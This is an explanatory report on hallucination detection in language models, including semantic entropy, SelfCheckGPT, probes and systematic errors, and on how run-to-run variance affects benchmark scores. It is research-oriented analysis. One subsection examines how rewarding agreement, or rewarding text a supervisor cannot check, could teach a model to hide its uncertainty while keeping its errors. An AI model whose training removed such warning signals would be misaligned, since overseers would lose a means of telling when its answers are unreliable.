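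AUROC doesn't measure how accurate a system becomes if it acts on the warnings, so Farquhar and colleagues also measured accuracy after refusing the most uncertain questions. If a model would get 70 of 100 questions right but refuses the 20 with the highest entropy, 12 of which it would have got wrong, it gets 62 of the remaining 80 right. Its accuracy rises from 70% to 77.5%, but it withholds eight correct answers. Averaging this accuracy over all possible cut-offs gives a single score, and semantic entropy again ranked first.

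How much a user can trust a warning also depends on how often the model is wrong. For example, a detector might flag 60% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones. If 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 180 wrong answers and 105 right ones, so most warnings are justified. If only 50 are wrong, it flags 30 wrong answers and about 143 right ones, so about five in six warnings are false alarms. The detector's AUROC is the same in both cases.

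### Checking a long passage

A biography contains dozens of claims, so two versions of it will hardly ever entail each other. An earlier method for this problem, SelfCheckGPT, needs only the text a model produces. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write a passage at temperature 0 and then 20 more from the same prompt at temperature 1. For each sentence of the first passage, they checked whether each of the other 20 supported it. If 16 do and 4 don't, the sentence scores 0.2, where 0 means full support and 1 means none.

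They tried five ways of checking:

- measuring how similar the sentences are
- generating quiz questions and comparing the answers
- counting how often the same words recur
- using a small model trained to spot contradictions
- asking a large language model whether the passage supports the sentence, yes or no

The test material was 238 Wikipedia-style passages, with 1,908 sentences in total. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the sentences. Asking a language model worked best, but it takes 20 queries per sentence, or about 160 for a typical eight-sentence passage.

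When a new passage happens to leave out a true fact, the yes-or-no version counts the omission as a lack of support. Farquhar and colleagues met a similar problem when they considered regenerating each sentence of a biography. One version might describe the person's family and the next their job, but this shows only that the model's output varies in which topic comes first.

They solve this by asking about each fact directly. A language model splits the passage into separate claims and, for each claim, writes six questions that the claim could answer. For the claim that an engineer was born in Leeds, one question might be "Where was the engineer born?" The original model answers each question three times, and the method computes the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. The claim's score is the average entropy over the six questions. If more than half of the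 answers say that the information is unknown or unavailable, the method sets the uncertainty to its maximum.

The researchers tested this method on GPT-4 biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. Of the 150 claims in the biographies, 45 were wrong. The method had a higher AUROC than either of two ways of asking GPT-4 whether a claim was true. It also gave higher accuracy until the system had refused about 20% of the claims, after which one of the alternatives was slightly more accurate. With only 45 wrong claims, a small difference in either direction is weak evidence. The researchers traced most of the method's errors to poor questions, some of which missed the obvious point of the claim. The method is also slow because it needs 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for the whole set.

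### Reducing the cost

Semantic entropy takes a lot of computation, even for short answers. OATML says about five runs are plenty, but estimates that the total, including the comparisons, is roughly ten times the computation of a single answer.

One remedy is to predict semantic entropy without repeated runs. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a hidden state to predict whether the semantic entropy would be high or low. To build the training data, they ran each question ten times and computed the entropy in the usual way. Once trained, the probe needs only one run. It can also make its prediction from the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model starts to answer.

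Training the probes requires knowing only how much the model's answers vary, not which answers are right. The probes generalized better to new kinds of question than probes trained directly on whether answers were right. Kossen and colleagues suggest that this is because uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness depends on outside facts. But the probes didn't perform as well as full sampling, and they require access to a model's hidden states, which most users of commercial models don't have.

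Another remedy is to estimate entropy better from fewer runs. Counting does badly with small samples because it gives no probability to meanings that haven't come up yet. The counted entropy is 0 whether two runs agree or ten do. The true entropy for a given question is unknown, so *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) checks estimates from ten answers against a reference value from 100.

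Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use Bayesian statistics instead. They start with a range of possible answer distributions, update it after every run, and average the entropy over the distributions that remain plausible. Suppose there are three possible meanings and every way of dividing the probability among them is equally plausible at first. The expected entropy starts at 0.83 and falls only slightly, to 0.78, after two matching answers. After ten it falls to 0.47, because ten matching answers are much stronger evidence of certainty than two.

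The first answer doesn't affect this calculation, because there is no other answer to compare it with. Ciosek and colleagues report that their full method is still useful after a single run, because it also uses the probability the model gave the text. If that probability is 0.9, all other meanings together have at most 0.1, so the entropy must be low.

The method also adjusts the number of runs for each question, stopping once the estimate is precise enough. It matched the AUROC of the original approach with 59% of the runs, or about six instead of ten. However, it needs text probabilities, so it can't reduce the number of runs as much for a model that returns only its answers.

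### How it compares with newer methods

*Why Don't You Know?* tested semantic entropy alongside 15 other methods on five models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1. It used 539 factual questions, each in three forms: one with a single right answer, one with several (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one too vague to answer without more information. The table gives AUROCs for four of the methods, averaged over the five models. The last column combines the vague and single-answer questions, with any definite answer to a vague question counted as wrong.

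| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | Some questions vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Stated confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Probability of one answer's text | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Semantic density scores an answer by how closely the other sampled answers match it in meaning, so it allows for partial similarity. It did best on questions with one right answer. All four methods did worse on questions with several, because correct answers to these can differ. For example, a model that answers "Royalists" half the time and "Parliamentarians" the other half has an entropy of 0.69 even when both answers are correct.

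In the bottom row, the probability of a single answer's text was almost as good a signal as semantic entropy, which weakens the case for paying for repeated runs. The small difference is probably partly due to the answers being short and factual, which left little room for the rewording that semantic entropy was designed to handle.

The scores behind these averages also differ widely between models. For Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.81 and stated confidence 0.69. For GPT-4.1, semantic entropy scored 0.73 and stated confidence 0.92. GPT-4.1 got only 28 of the single-answer questions wrong, so its two figures are imprecise, but the gap between them is probably too wide to be due to chance.

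Results for two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, don't support relying on a strong model's stated confidence alone. *Why Don't You Know?* used a score that is 0 for refusing questions at random and 1 for refusing the questions the model gets wrong first. On single-answer questions, the best method based on comparing sampled answers scored 0.75 for GPT-5.4 and 0.62 for GPT-5.6, while stated confidence scored 0.63 and 0.48. When vague questions were included, stated confidence scored higher for both models. This part of the study left out semantic entropy, although the text-only version would have worked.

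Semantic entropy's results vary widely from one test to another. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), its AUROC for the very small Llama 3.2 1B was 0.77 on one set of questions and 0.54 on another. The second figure has a wide margin of error, and the model's accuracy stayed around 4% on average as it refused more questions, so there were few right answers to distinguish from wrong ones. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) found that right answers tended to score as more suspect than wrong ones. That test used models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and only 600 answers, so it is a poor guide to larger models.

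*BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy, 0.579 for approximations of SelfCheckGPT, and 0.825 for the best run of its own detector. The detector's developers have an interest in it scoring well. It also uses semantic entropy as one of its 31 signals, so the result supports combining semantic entropy with other signals more than it supports dropping it.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, running 16 detectors on 17 datasets that included summaries, computer code and software tool use as well as questions. Which detector did best depended on the task and the model. Access to a model's internal state raised the best achievable scores but did not reliably improve results. Collecting the material a detector needs, such as repeated answers, often accounted for most of the resources used.

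Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested four models in five languages and found that detectors trained on internal states beat both semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT. The trained detectors had an advantage because they had learned from marked answers to the same kind of question. When one type of detector learned only from English questions about capital cities, its AUROC fell by about a fifth on German questions and a third on Urdu ones. Semantic entropy can be used even when no marked answers are available.

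## When do repeated answers mislead about what a model knows?

A model can repeat the same falsehood in every run, so matching answers don't prove that it knows the answer. Its answers can also differ when it is able to answer correctly, or when the question has more than one right answer, so variation doesn't always mean that it is guessing.

### The same wrong answer every time

A systematic error is a wrong answer that a model repeats in most or all runs. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that models repeat in every run. They asked four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters trivia and science questions and collected their wrong answers under greedy decoding. For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the error as repeated if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and as varying otherwise.

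They then measured how well several detectors distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. The ranges below are AUROCs across the four models and two question sets.

| Method | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's text | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
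| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a probe of a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC collapses on repeated errors mostly because of arithmetic. A repeated error has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible value, so at best it ties with a right answer. If 80% of the right answers also have an entropy of 0, each tie counts as half and the AUROC is 0.40. The other rows are more informative because they show that even a probe detects repeated errors less well than varying ones.

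In the last row, a second model reads the first one's answer, and another probe reads the second model's internal state. This helps because models rarely share the same repeated errors. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same one 9.6% of the time.

The problem seems to persist in larger models. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, Tan and colleagues found that errors that varied between runs became much rarer as models grew, while repeated errors stayed about level or became slightly more common. If a small model makes 300 errors on a test, 60 of them repeated, and a larger one makes 120 on the same test, again with 60 repeated, semantic entropy would miss a fifth of the small model's errors and half of the larger model's.

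More errors count as repeated when the temperature is lower. In the bridge example, an answer with a probability of 0.7 at a temperature of 1 has a probability of about 0.91 at a temperature of 0.5. The chance that all 15 runs give that answer rises from 0.5% to nearly 25%. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues classed as repeated would therefore have varied at a temperature of 1.

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports error rates for questions on which all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning. For Qwen3-8B, the shared answer was wrong on 44% of such questions in a Chinese factual test and 25% in TriviaQA, an English trivia set. For Baidu's ERNIE-21B, the figures were 23% and 14%. Unanimity is some evidence that an answer is correct, but how much depends heavily on the model and the questions.

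Ma and colleagues propose a remedy that uses information lost when scores are converted to probabilities. Two tokens with scores of 12 and 10 get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do two tokens with scores of 2 and 0, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. Ma and colleagues argue that the overall level of the scores is also informative, since it tends to be higher on subjects that the training data covered well. Their measure, semantic energy, groups answers by meaning as before, then averages the raw scores of the tokens in each group, and low scores mark an answer as suspect.

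On the unanimous questions, where semantic entropy always has an AUROC of 0.50, semantic energy reached 0.59 to 0.67, which is a real but weak signal. Ma and colleagues concede that the usual training objective doesn't fix the level of the scores, so the level isn't guaranteed to mean anything. The method also needs the raw scores, which services that return only text don't provide.

### Misconceptions and errors made despite knowledge

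Some of the errors that models repeat are common misconceptions. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out such misconceptions, is therefore especially poorly suited to semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on TruthfulQA using four models. Semantic entropy scored between 0.55 and 0.60, while probes of the models' internal states scored between 0.80 and 0.94.

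The probes were trained on marked right and wrong answers to other TruthfulQA questions, while semantic entropy used none, so the comparison doesn't establish that the models "knew" the truth all along. The probes were also tested on answers that the researchers supplied, rather than the models' own. When Cho and colleagues applied probes trained only on TruthfulQA to ordinary question sets, average scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.66. Training on several sets at once brought them back to between 0.73 and 0.91 for models with at least a billion parameters.

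Reading the model's internal state also lost its advantage over output-based methods on ordinary questions. With Qwen2-7B, measuring how likely the model was to call an answer true scored 0.93 to 0.95 on three standard sets, about as well as reading the internal state.

In another experiment, the researchers tested whether the internal signal affects what a model writes. They pushed Qwen2-7B's internal state towards the "correct" side as it answered TruthfulQA questions, and its error rate fell from 56% to 52%. Pushing the other way raised the error rate to 61%, while a random push of the same kind had almost no effect. So the signal does affect the model's answers, but strengthening it fixed few of the errors.

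Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each question six times, with three worked examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as known only if all six answers were right. They then asked about the same facts using other prompts, including ordinary requests for help and instructions to be accurate. With these prompts, the models got between 4% and 14% of the known facts wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and meticulous.

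Between 9% and 43% of these errors looked confident, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. That is, they passed a certainty threshold chosen to best separate right answers from wrong ones. For the chat versions of the models, the range was 15% to 31% when certainty was measured by semantic entropy. The confident errors also recurred on the same facts under different prompts more often than a random selection of errors did, so they were not just noise around the threshold.

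Simhi and colleagues checked their definition of knowledge by pushing the models' internal states towards truthful answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known facts, compared with 5% to 7% on questions that the models had failed all six times. The gap supports distinguishing between the two kinds of error, although most errors of both kinds remained.

Repeating the question might not expose an error like this. If the model answers "Arctic fox" in all ten runs of the second prompt, more runs of that prompt only make the wrong answer seem more certain.

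### Another meaning of "confabulation"

Two papers use the word "confabulation" in nearly opposite senses. The Farquhar paper uses it for arbitrary errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses it for wrong answers that the model gives without ever expressing doubt and that no rewording, change of instruction or change of sampling settings corrects. If any of those changes does produce the right answer, the paper calls the error a semantic illusion.

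Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" differently from this report. Suppose a bridge opened in 1931, but a model answers 1932 whatever the wording or settings. Kim and colleagues call this a confabulation, while this report calls it a systematic error. If the model sometimes answers 1932 and sometimes 1931, this report calls the wrong answers confabulations, and Kim and colleagues call them semantic illusions. The two uses of "confabulation" overlap only when the model gives a different wrong year each time and never the right one.

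### Ambiguous questions

Answers can also vary because of the question. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, as distinct from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which has no single answer until someone names the sport. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that a model that knows the answer may still produce several valid responses, either because the question is ambiguous or the answer has several correct phrasings.

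Grouping answers by meaning accounts for differences in phrasing, but not for ambiguous questions or clear questions with several right answers, like the one about the factions in the English Civil War. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) criticises semantic entropy for treating variety among right answers as uncertainty.

Clarifying the question first is one way to separate the two sources. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) proposes generating several clarified versions of the question and comparing the model's answers to each. The method attributes disagreement between versions to the question and any uncertainty that remains within each version to the model.

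Entropy can measure how much of the variation comes from ambiguity and how much from ignorance. Suppose the town has a road bridge and a railway bridge, and "When did the bridge open?" is equally likely to mean either. The model always says 1931 when asked about the road bridge, but when asked about the railway bridge it says 1874 half the time and 1880 half the time. The combined distribution is 50% for 1931 and 25% for each of the other years, with an entropy of 1.04. The entropy is 0 for the road bridge question alone and 0.69 for the railway bridge question alone, and their average, 0.35, is the part due to ignorance. The remaining 0.69 is due to ambiguity, and asking "Which bridge?" would remove it.

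*From Answers to Interpretations* argues that a model's answers are a poor measure of ambiguity because they also reflect the model's ignorance. A model that knows nothing about either bridge may guess one year for the road bridge and another for the railway bridge, and the difference will look like ambiguity. The paper recommends counting the plausible interpretations without generating any answers, and reports that this detects ambiguity better and with less computation.

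Disagreement between answers can be a misleading warning when the question is unclear. A question about a safe dose that leaves out the patient's age may get several answers, each right for some patients. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a study of medical questions, cites evidence that standard uncertainty measures become much less reliable when the question is unclear.

Knowing that a question is ambiguous helps to interpret the spread of answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding an ambiguity signal to the usual uncertainty measures improved error prediction for every model and dataset tested, with an AUROC of up to 0.904 on TriviaQA. However, the system needed training questions already labelled for ambiguity.

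### Right answers that models rarely give

A model that holds the relevant information can still give varied or wrong answers to a clear question with one right answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) examined the probabilities a model assigns to the first token of its answer. In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The tokens that could begin it had a total probability of about 0.50, including 0.24 for "Saint", 0.13 for "C" and 0.12 for "St". But the most likely single token was "Mos", the start of a different answer, at 0.31, so greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, picked "Mos".

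Repeated runs would probably have recovered the right answer in this case. At a temperature of 1, about half the runs would begin with a form of the right answer and 31% with the wrong one, so grouping answers by meaning and taking the largest cluster would favour the cathedral. The variation comes from different ways of starting the right name as well as from runs that start with the wrong one.

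Nine chat models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters assigned a probability of at least 0.2 to a first token that fits the right answer in between 16% and 47% of the cases where they answered wrongly. This share rose with size in both model families. Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models more often give wrong answers to questions they know the answer to.

The headline range overstates how often this happens. In about 80% of these cases, the model chose a fitting first token and then went wrong. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", the probability on "Adam" is weak evidence that the model favored the economist. The stricter cases, in which the model put at least 0.2 on the right answer's first tokens but chose a token that didn't fit, made up only 3% to 10% of all errors, though they became more common with size. In the large chat models, the usual cause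 was that one wrong token had more probability than the right one, and no longer that the right answer was split among spellings. Voting over more runs would not fix these errors.

A right answer can be much harder to reach. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested three models on about 1,700 questions with a single right answer, such as who wrote a book or who someone married. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, and added the right answer to the list if it hadn't come up.

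The researchers defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Two wordings of the right answer and five wrong answers make ten right-wrong pairs. A method that ranks the right answer higher in eight of them scores 0.8. They compared methods that use only the model's token probabilities with a classifier that reads its internal state. The classifier scored higher for all three models, by 40% on average, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

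On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once. Gekhman and colleagues say that the model knows these facts but almost never generates them, so any measure based on repeated answers would count them as unknown.

I would not read the 9% as a precise count of hidden facts, because a classifier will sometimes rank the right answer first by luck, especially when there are few wrong answers to rank it against.

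Choosing the sampled answer that the classifier scored highest raised accuracy by 12% relative to greedy decoding. A further 40% gain was not possible because the right answers never appeared among the samples.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests whether a model has stored a fact that it fails to recall, without access to the model's internal state. It supplies the first token of the right answer and lets the model write the rest. As a control, it also supplies the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type that were equally likely beforehand. The paper cites Calderon and colleagues (2026), who found that even the most capable models fail on facts mainly because they can't recall them, rather than because they never stored them.

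### A consistent "I don't know"

Suppose a model answers "I don't know" in all ten runs of the bridge question. The replies share one meaning, so the entropy is 0 and the agreement rate is 100%. Ten answers of "1931" would give the same figures. A program that uses low entropy as a sign of knowledge would therefore count "I don't know" among the answers the model knows best.

Repeated answers can also mislead when the model declines to answer in some runs. If six runs give "I don't know" and four give 1931, the entropy is 0.67, the same as for a six-to-four split between two years, and a majority vote returns the refusal. Counting refusals separately is more useful because it shows that the model declined 60% of the time and gave the same year whenever it answered. Farquhar and colleagues' method for biographies has a special rule for such replies, and a system that uses entropy on short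 answers needs one too.

How often models persist in confident errors depends on the prompt. Kim and colleagues labelled the wrong answers of two models, first when the instructions asked only for an answer, then when they also allowed "I don't know". The share of errors labelled as expressing uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%, and the share labelled as persistent and confident fell from 36% to 4%. A question counted as uncertain if even one reply across all the wordings and settings expressed doubt, so the models may not have declined to answer every time.

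Seven uncertainty-based detectors gave their highest average scores to the questions on which the model expressed doubt. This doesn't contradict the arithmetic above, because the detectors use a variety of signals, including the wording of the reply and the model's internal state, and the experiment didn't measure entropy over repeated refusals. The detectors did badly on a more important group, missing half of the confident errors that persisted even when the model could decline to answer.

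### How training narrows the answers

Post-training, which turns a base model into a chatbot, usually includes training on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. It tends to make the model's answers more alike.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured how often ten sampled answers to a TruthfulQA question all had the same meaning. This happened on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the chat version. In the paper's main test, the figure was 40%. On those questions, methods that compare samples have an AUROC of 0.500, because every question gets the same score. The entropy of the individual token choices was still somewhat useful, with an AUROC of 0.603. Semantic energy did about as well on unanimous answers, so two quite different signals suggest that a little information remains when the answers don't vary.

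Yeom and colleagues found a similar pattern in token probabilities. When a chat model chose a wrong first token over the right answer, the probability of that token rose with model size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in the Qwen family and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama family. In base models it stayed near 0.30 at every size. Simhi and colleagues found that Mistral's chat model also gave its errors higher probabilities than the base model did. On known facts, about a fifth of the base model's errors had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of the chat model's had 0.9 or more.

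When a question has one right answer, such as the year the bridge opened, a model that settles on that answer has improved. But narrowing is a problem when it happens just as much on questions the model gets wrong, or on questions that should have varied answers. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a simple example of a question that should have varied answers. Asked for a random number between 1 and 10, GPT-4o may say 7 more than 60% of the time. They argue that post-training damages calibration that base models often have, and that voting over many runs stops working when the runs are "narrow variations of the same flawed logic".

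Other results in *The Alignment Tax* suggest that some post-training recipes narrow a model's answers a great deal and others barely do. The share of questions for which all the repeated answers had the same meaning was only 5.5% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 1.0% for Mistral 7B and 0.5% for Tulu 3, a Llama model that had been through several stages of post-training. Anyone relying on disagreement between answers as a warning should check that it still works whenever the model changes.

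### What if training rewards agreement?

Rewarding a model for giving the same answer in every run is attractive because it needs no answer key. Ma and colleagues cite two 2025 papers on a related method, which trains models to minimise the entropy of their outputs. Either method could remove the evidence of a model's uncertainty without removing its errors.

A small calculation shows how. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.45, the right one has 0.35, and four others have 0.05 each. Training rewards each run by the share of other runs that match it. The wrong answer then earns 0.45 on average, the right one 0.35 and the others 0.05. The average reward over all runs is

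0.45² + 0.35² + 4 × 0.05² ≈ 0.34

Training raises the probability of answers that receive more reward than average. At first the two leading answers, one right and one wrong, both become more likely, but the wrong one does so faster. As it becomes more common, the average reward rises and soon exceeds the right answer's reward, so the right answer's probability falls. In the end every run gives the wrong answer, and the entropy of the answers is 0.

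If the right answer had been the most common one at the start, the same process would have made every run right. After training, a single run is therefore about as accurate as a majority vote was before it, and benchmark scores may well rise. But training also removes the original 45-to-35 split, which was a useful warning.

A theoretical argument in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) supports this. It concerns a supervisor who sees only a model's text and lacks the resources to check some of its claims. If a true statement and a plausible fabrication look identical to the supervisor, they earn the same reward, so training can't teach the model to treat them differently. A reward for agreement has the same limitation, because it depends on whether answers match, regardless of whether they are true.

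Mason and Anand propose looking at token probabilities instead of text, and report an AUC of 0.757 for token entropy across four model families. They argue that this signal can be trusted because, under standard training, a model can't adjust its entropy without also affecting its accuracy. That argument would be weaker if training rewarded low entropy directly.

The evidence against the worry is indirect. OpenAI's o1-preview was trained extensively with rewards, yet the frequency of its answers roughly matched their accuracy. In Althoubi's tests, agreement remained a good guide to correctness on maths when Qwen3's reasoning mode was on. The small calculation treats each question separately, whereas real training changes many answers at once, and rewards for verified answers on some questions might keep agreement a good guide to correctness on others. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level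 Reward* proposes a reward that favours agreement only when it tracks correctness.

None of these examples isolates the effect of rewarding agreement. A direct test would measure the AUROC of semantic entropy on the same questions before and after training with only that reward, and count how many of the remaining errors had become unanimous.

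## How far does run-to-run variance distort benchmark scores?

A benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of questions or tasks, so lucky and unlucky results on different questions partly cancel out. But on a set of 500 programming tasks, two runs of the same system with identical settings can still easily differ by two points, and developers often announce gains of that size.

Scores also vary with the choice of questions, since another equally suitable set would have produced a different score even from a model that never changed its answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to separate this variation from run-to-run variation.

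### Which questions, and which answers

Suppose a benchmark has N questions drawn at random from a large pool, and a model answers each one R times. The variance of its average score is

(between-question variance)/N + (mean within-question variance)/(NR)

The between-question variance measures how much the probability of success, p, differs from one question to another. The within-question variance, p(1 − p), is the run-to-run variance of a single right-or-wrong score. The number of runs, R, appears only in the within-question term, so extra runs reduce only that term, and reducing the between-question term requires more questions.

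The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

Take a benchmark of 100 questions. A model has a 0.95 chance of success on 50 of them, 0.5 on 20 and 0.05 on the other 30, so its average score is 59%. The mean within-question variance is

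0.5 × 0.0475 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.0475 = 0.088

The between-question variance is the average of p² minus the square of the average p, or 0.502 − 0.348 = 0.154. With one run per question, the standard error is √(0.154/100 + 0.088/100), or 4.9 percentage points.

| Runs per question | Standard error for new questions of the same kind | Standard error for these 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 3.0 points |
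| 10 | 4.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Unlimited | 3.9 points | 0 |

The last column leaves out the between-question term because the questions stay the same. The right number of runs therefore depends on the claim. Ten runs make "the model scores 59% on these 100 questions" much more precise, but add little precision to "the model can solve 59% of problems like these". For the second claim, asking 1,000 different questions once each would be far better and require the same number of answers, lowering the standard error to 1.6 points.

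*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, calls the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. People who quote a score usually care about generalized accuracy, since few of them need answers to the benchmark's particular questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives some exceptions, such as famous open problems in mathematics or a driving test whose questions are public.

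Two tests with the same average score can differ greatly in how much of their variance comes from repeated runs and how much from differences between questions. In an example from NIST's *New Report*, which summarises work by Keller and colleagues, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, the models were more consistent from run to run on each table question, but their success varied more from one table question to the next. Repeating the test would therefore reduce the uncertainty in the logic score more than in the table score.

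*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses 52 runs of a single coding task for each pairing it compares. These runs can show in detail how results vary on that task, but not how well a system would do on other tasks.

### How far identical runs spread

The largest measurement of this kind concerns agents, models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that automated tests can check. They ran each model with two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and at two temperatures. They repeated each of the twelve combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all.

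The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce this variation.

A trivial difference between two attempts can decide whether a model solves a task. Qwen3-32B tried twice to add a feature to Django, a web framework, at temperature 0. Both attempts began with the same 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first attempt searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

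Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent. A 1-point improvement takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. The calculation includes only the variation between runs on the same 500 tasks, so nine runs may be enough to establish that one agent is better on SWE-bench Verified, but not that it is better at fixing software in general.

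Scores on a smaller benchmark can vary much more. LiveMCPBench has 95 tasks in which an agent must find and use the right software tools. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran it 23 times with the same setup. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks). The mean was 69.4% and the standard deviation was 5.4 points.

The standard deviation is more useful than the 18.9-point range, because a range tends to widen as runs are added. Based on the standard deviation, two single runs will typically differ by about 6 points, while the average of all 23 runs has a standard error of only 1.1 points.

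Even 5.4 points is surprisingly high. If every task had the same 69.4% chance of success, independently of the others, the standard deviation would be

√(0.694 × 0.306/95) = 0.047

or 4.7 points, and differences in difficulty between tasks would make it smaller. The excess may be an accident of having only 23 runs. It may also mean that something affected many tasks in the same run, such as a tool that went offline. Vaghasiya and colleagues point out that the spread combines variation in the agent with variation in the automated grader, and their experiment can't separate the two.

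### What repetition can buy

The variance formula puts a limit on how much repetition can improve a single model's score as a measure of general ability. Dividing the variance with one run by the variance with unlimited runs gives

1 + (mean within-question variance)/(between-question variance)

In the 100-question example, unlimited repetition would reduce the variance by a factor of 1.57. The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so the interval would narrow by 1 − 1/√1.57, or about 20%.

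*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this ceiling for code-writing. The study gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming-puzzle website that marks solutions automatically. Each model tried each problem five times with each of two prompts. Unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the most variable one. Repetition would help so little because on about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five.

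The ceiling depends on the benchmark and its settings. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 for most models, which is lower than usual for tests with repeated attempts, and they warn that a test with more problems of middling difficulty would have a higher ceiling. The SWE-bench results do suggest a higher one. One agent averaged 34.4% across 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. That implies a mean within-question variance of about 500 × 0.015² = 0.11, half the total variance of 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.23. Unlimited repetition would then narrow the interval by nearly 30%. This estimate is rough because it rests on ten runs.

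Cost also affects the choice between more runs and more questions. A good new question can be expensive, because someone has to write it, check the answer and make sure that the model hasn't seen it in training. Zhou and colleagues show that, for a fixed budget, the most precise design uses

R = √((within-question variance/between-question variance) × (cost of a question/cost of a run))

In the 100-question example, about eight runs per question is best if a new question costs as much as 100 runs. If a new question costs no more than one run, it is better to run each question once and spend the money on more questions instead of repeat runs.

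An R slightly off the best value reduces precision only a little. Zhou and colleagues argue that the better reason to repeat a test like theirs is to estimate the two variances. One run can't distinguish a model that always solves the same 59 questions from one that has a 59% chance on every question. Two or three runs are enough to estimate the difference.

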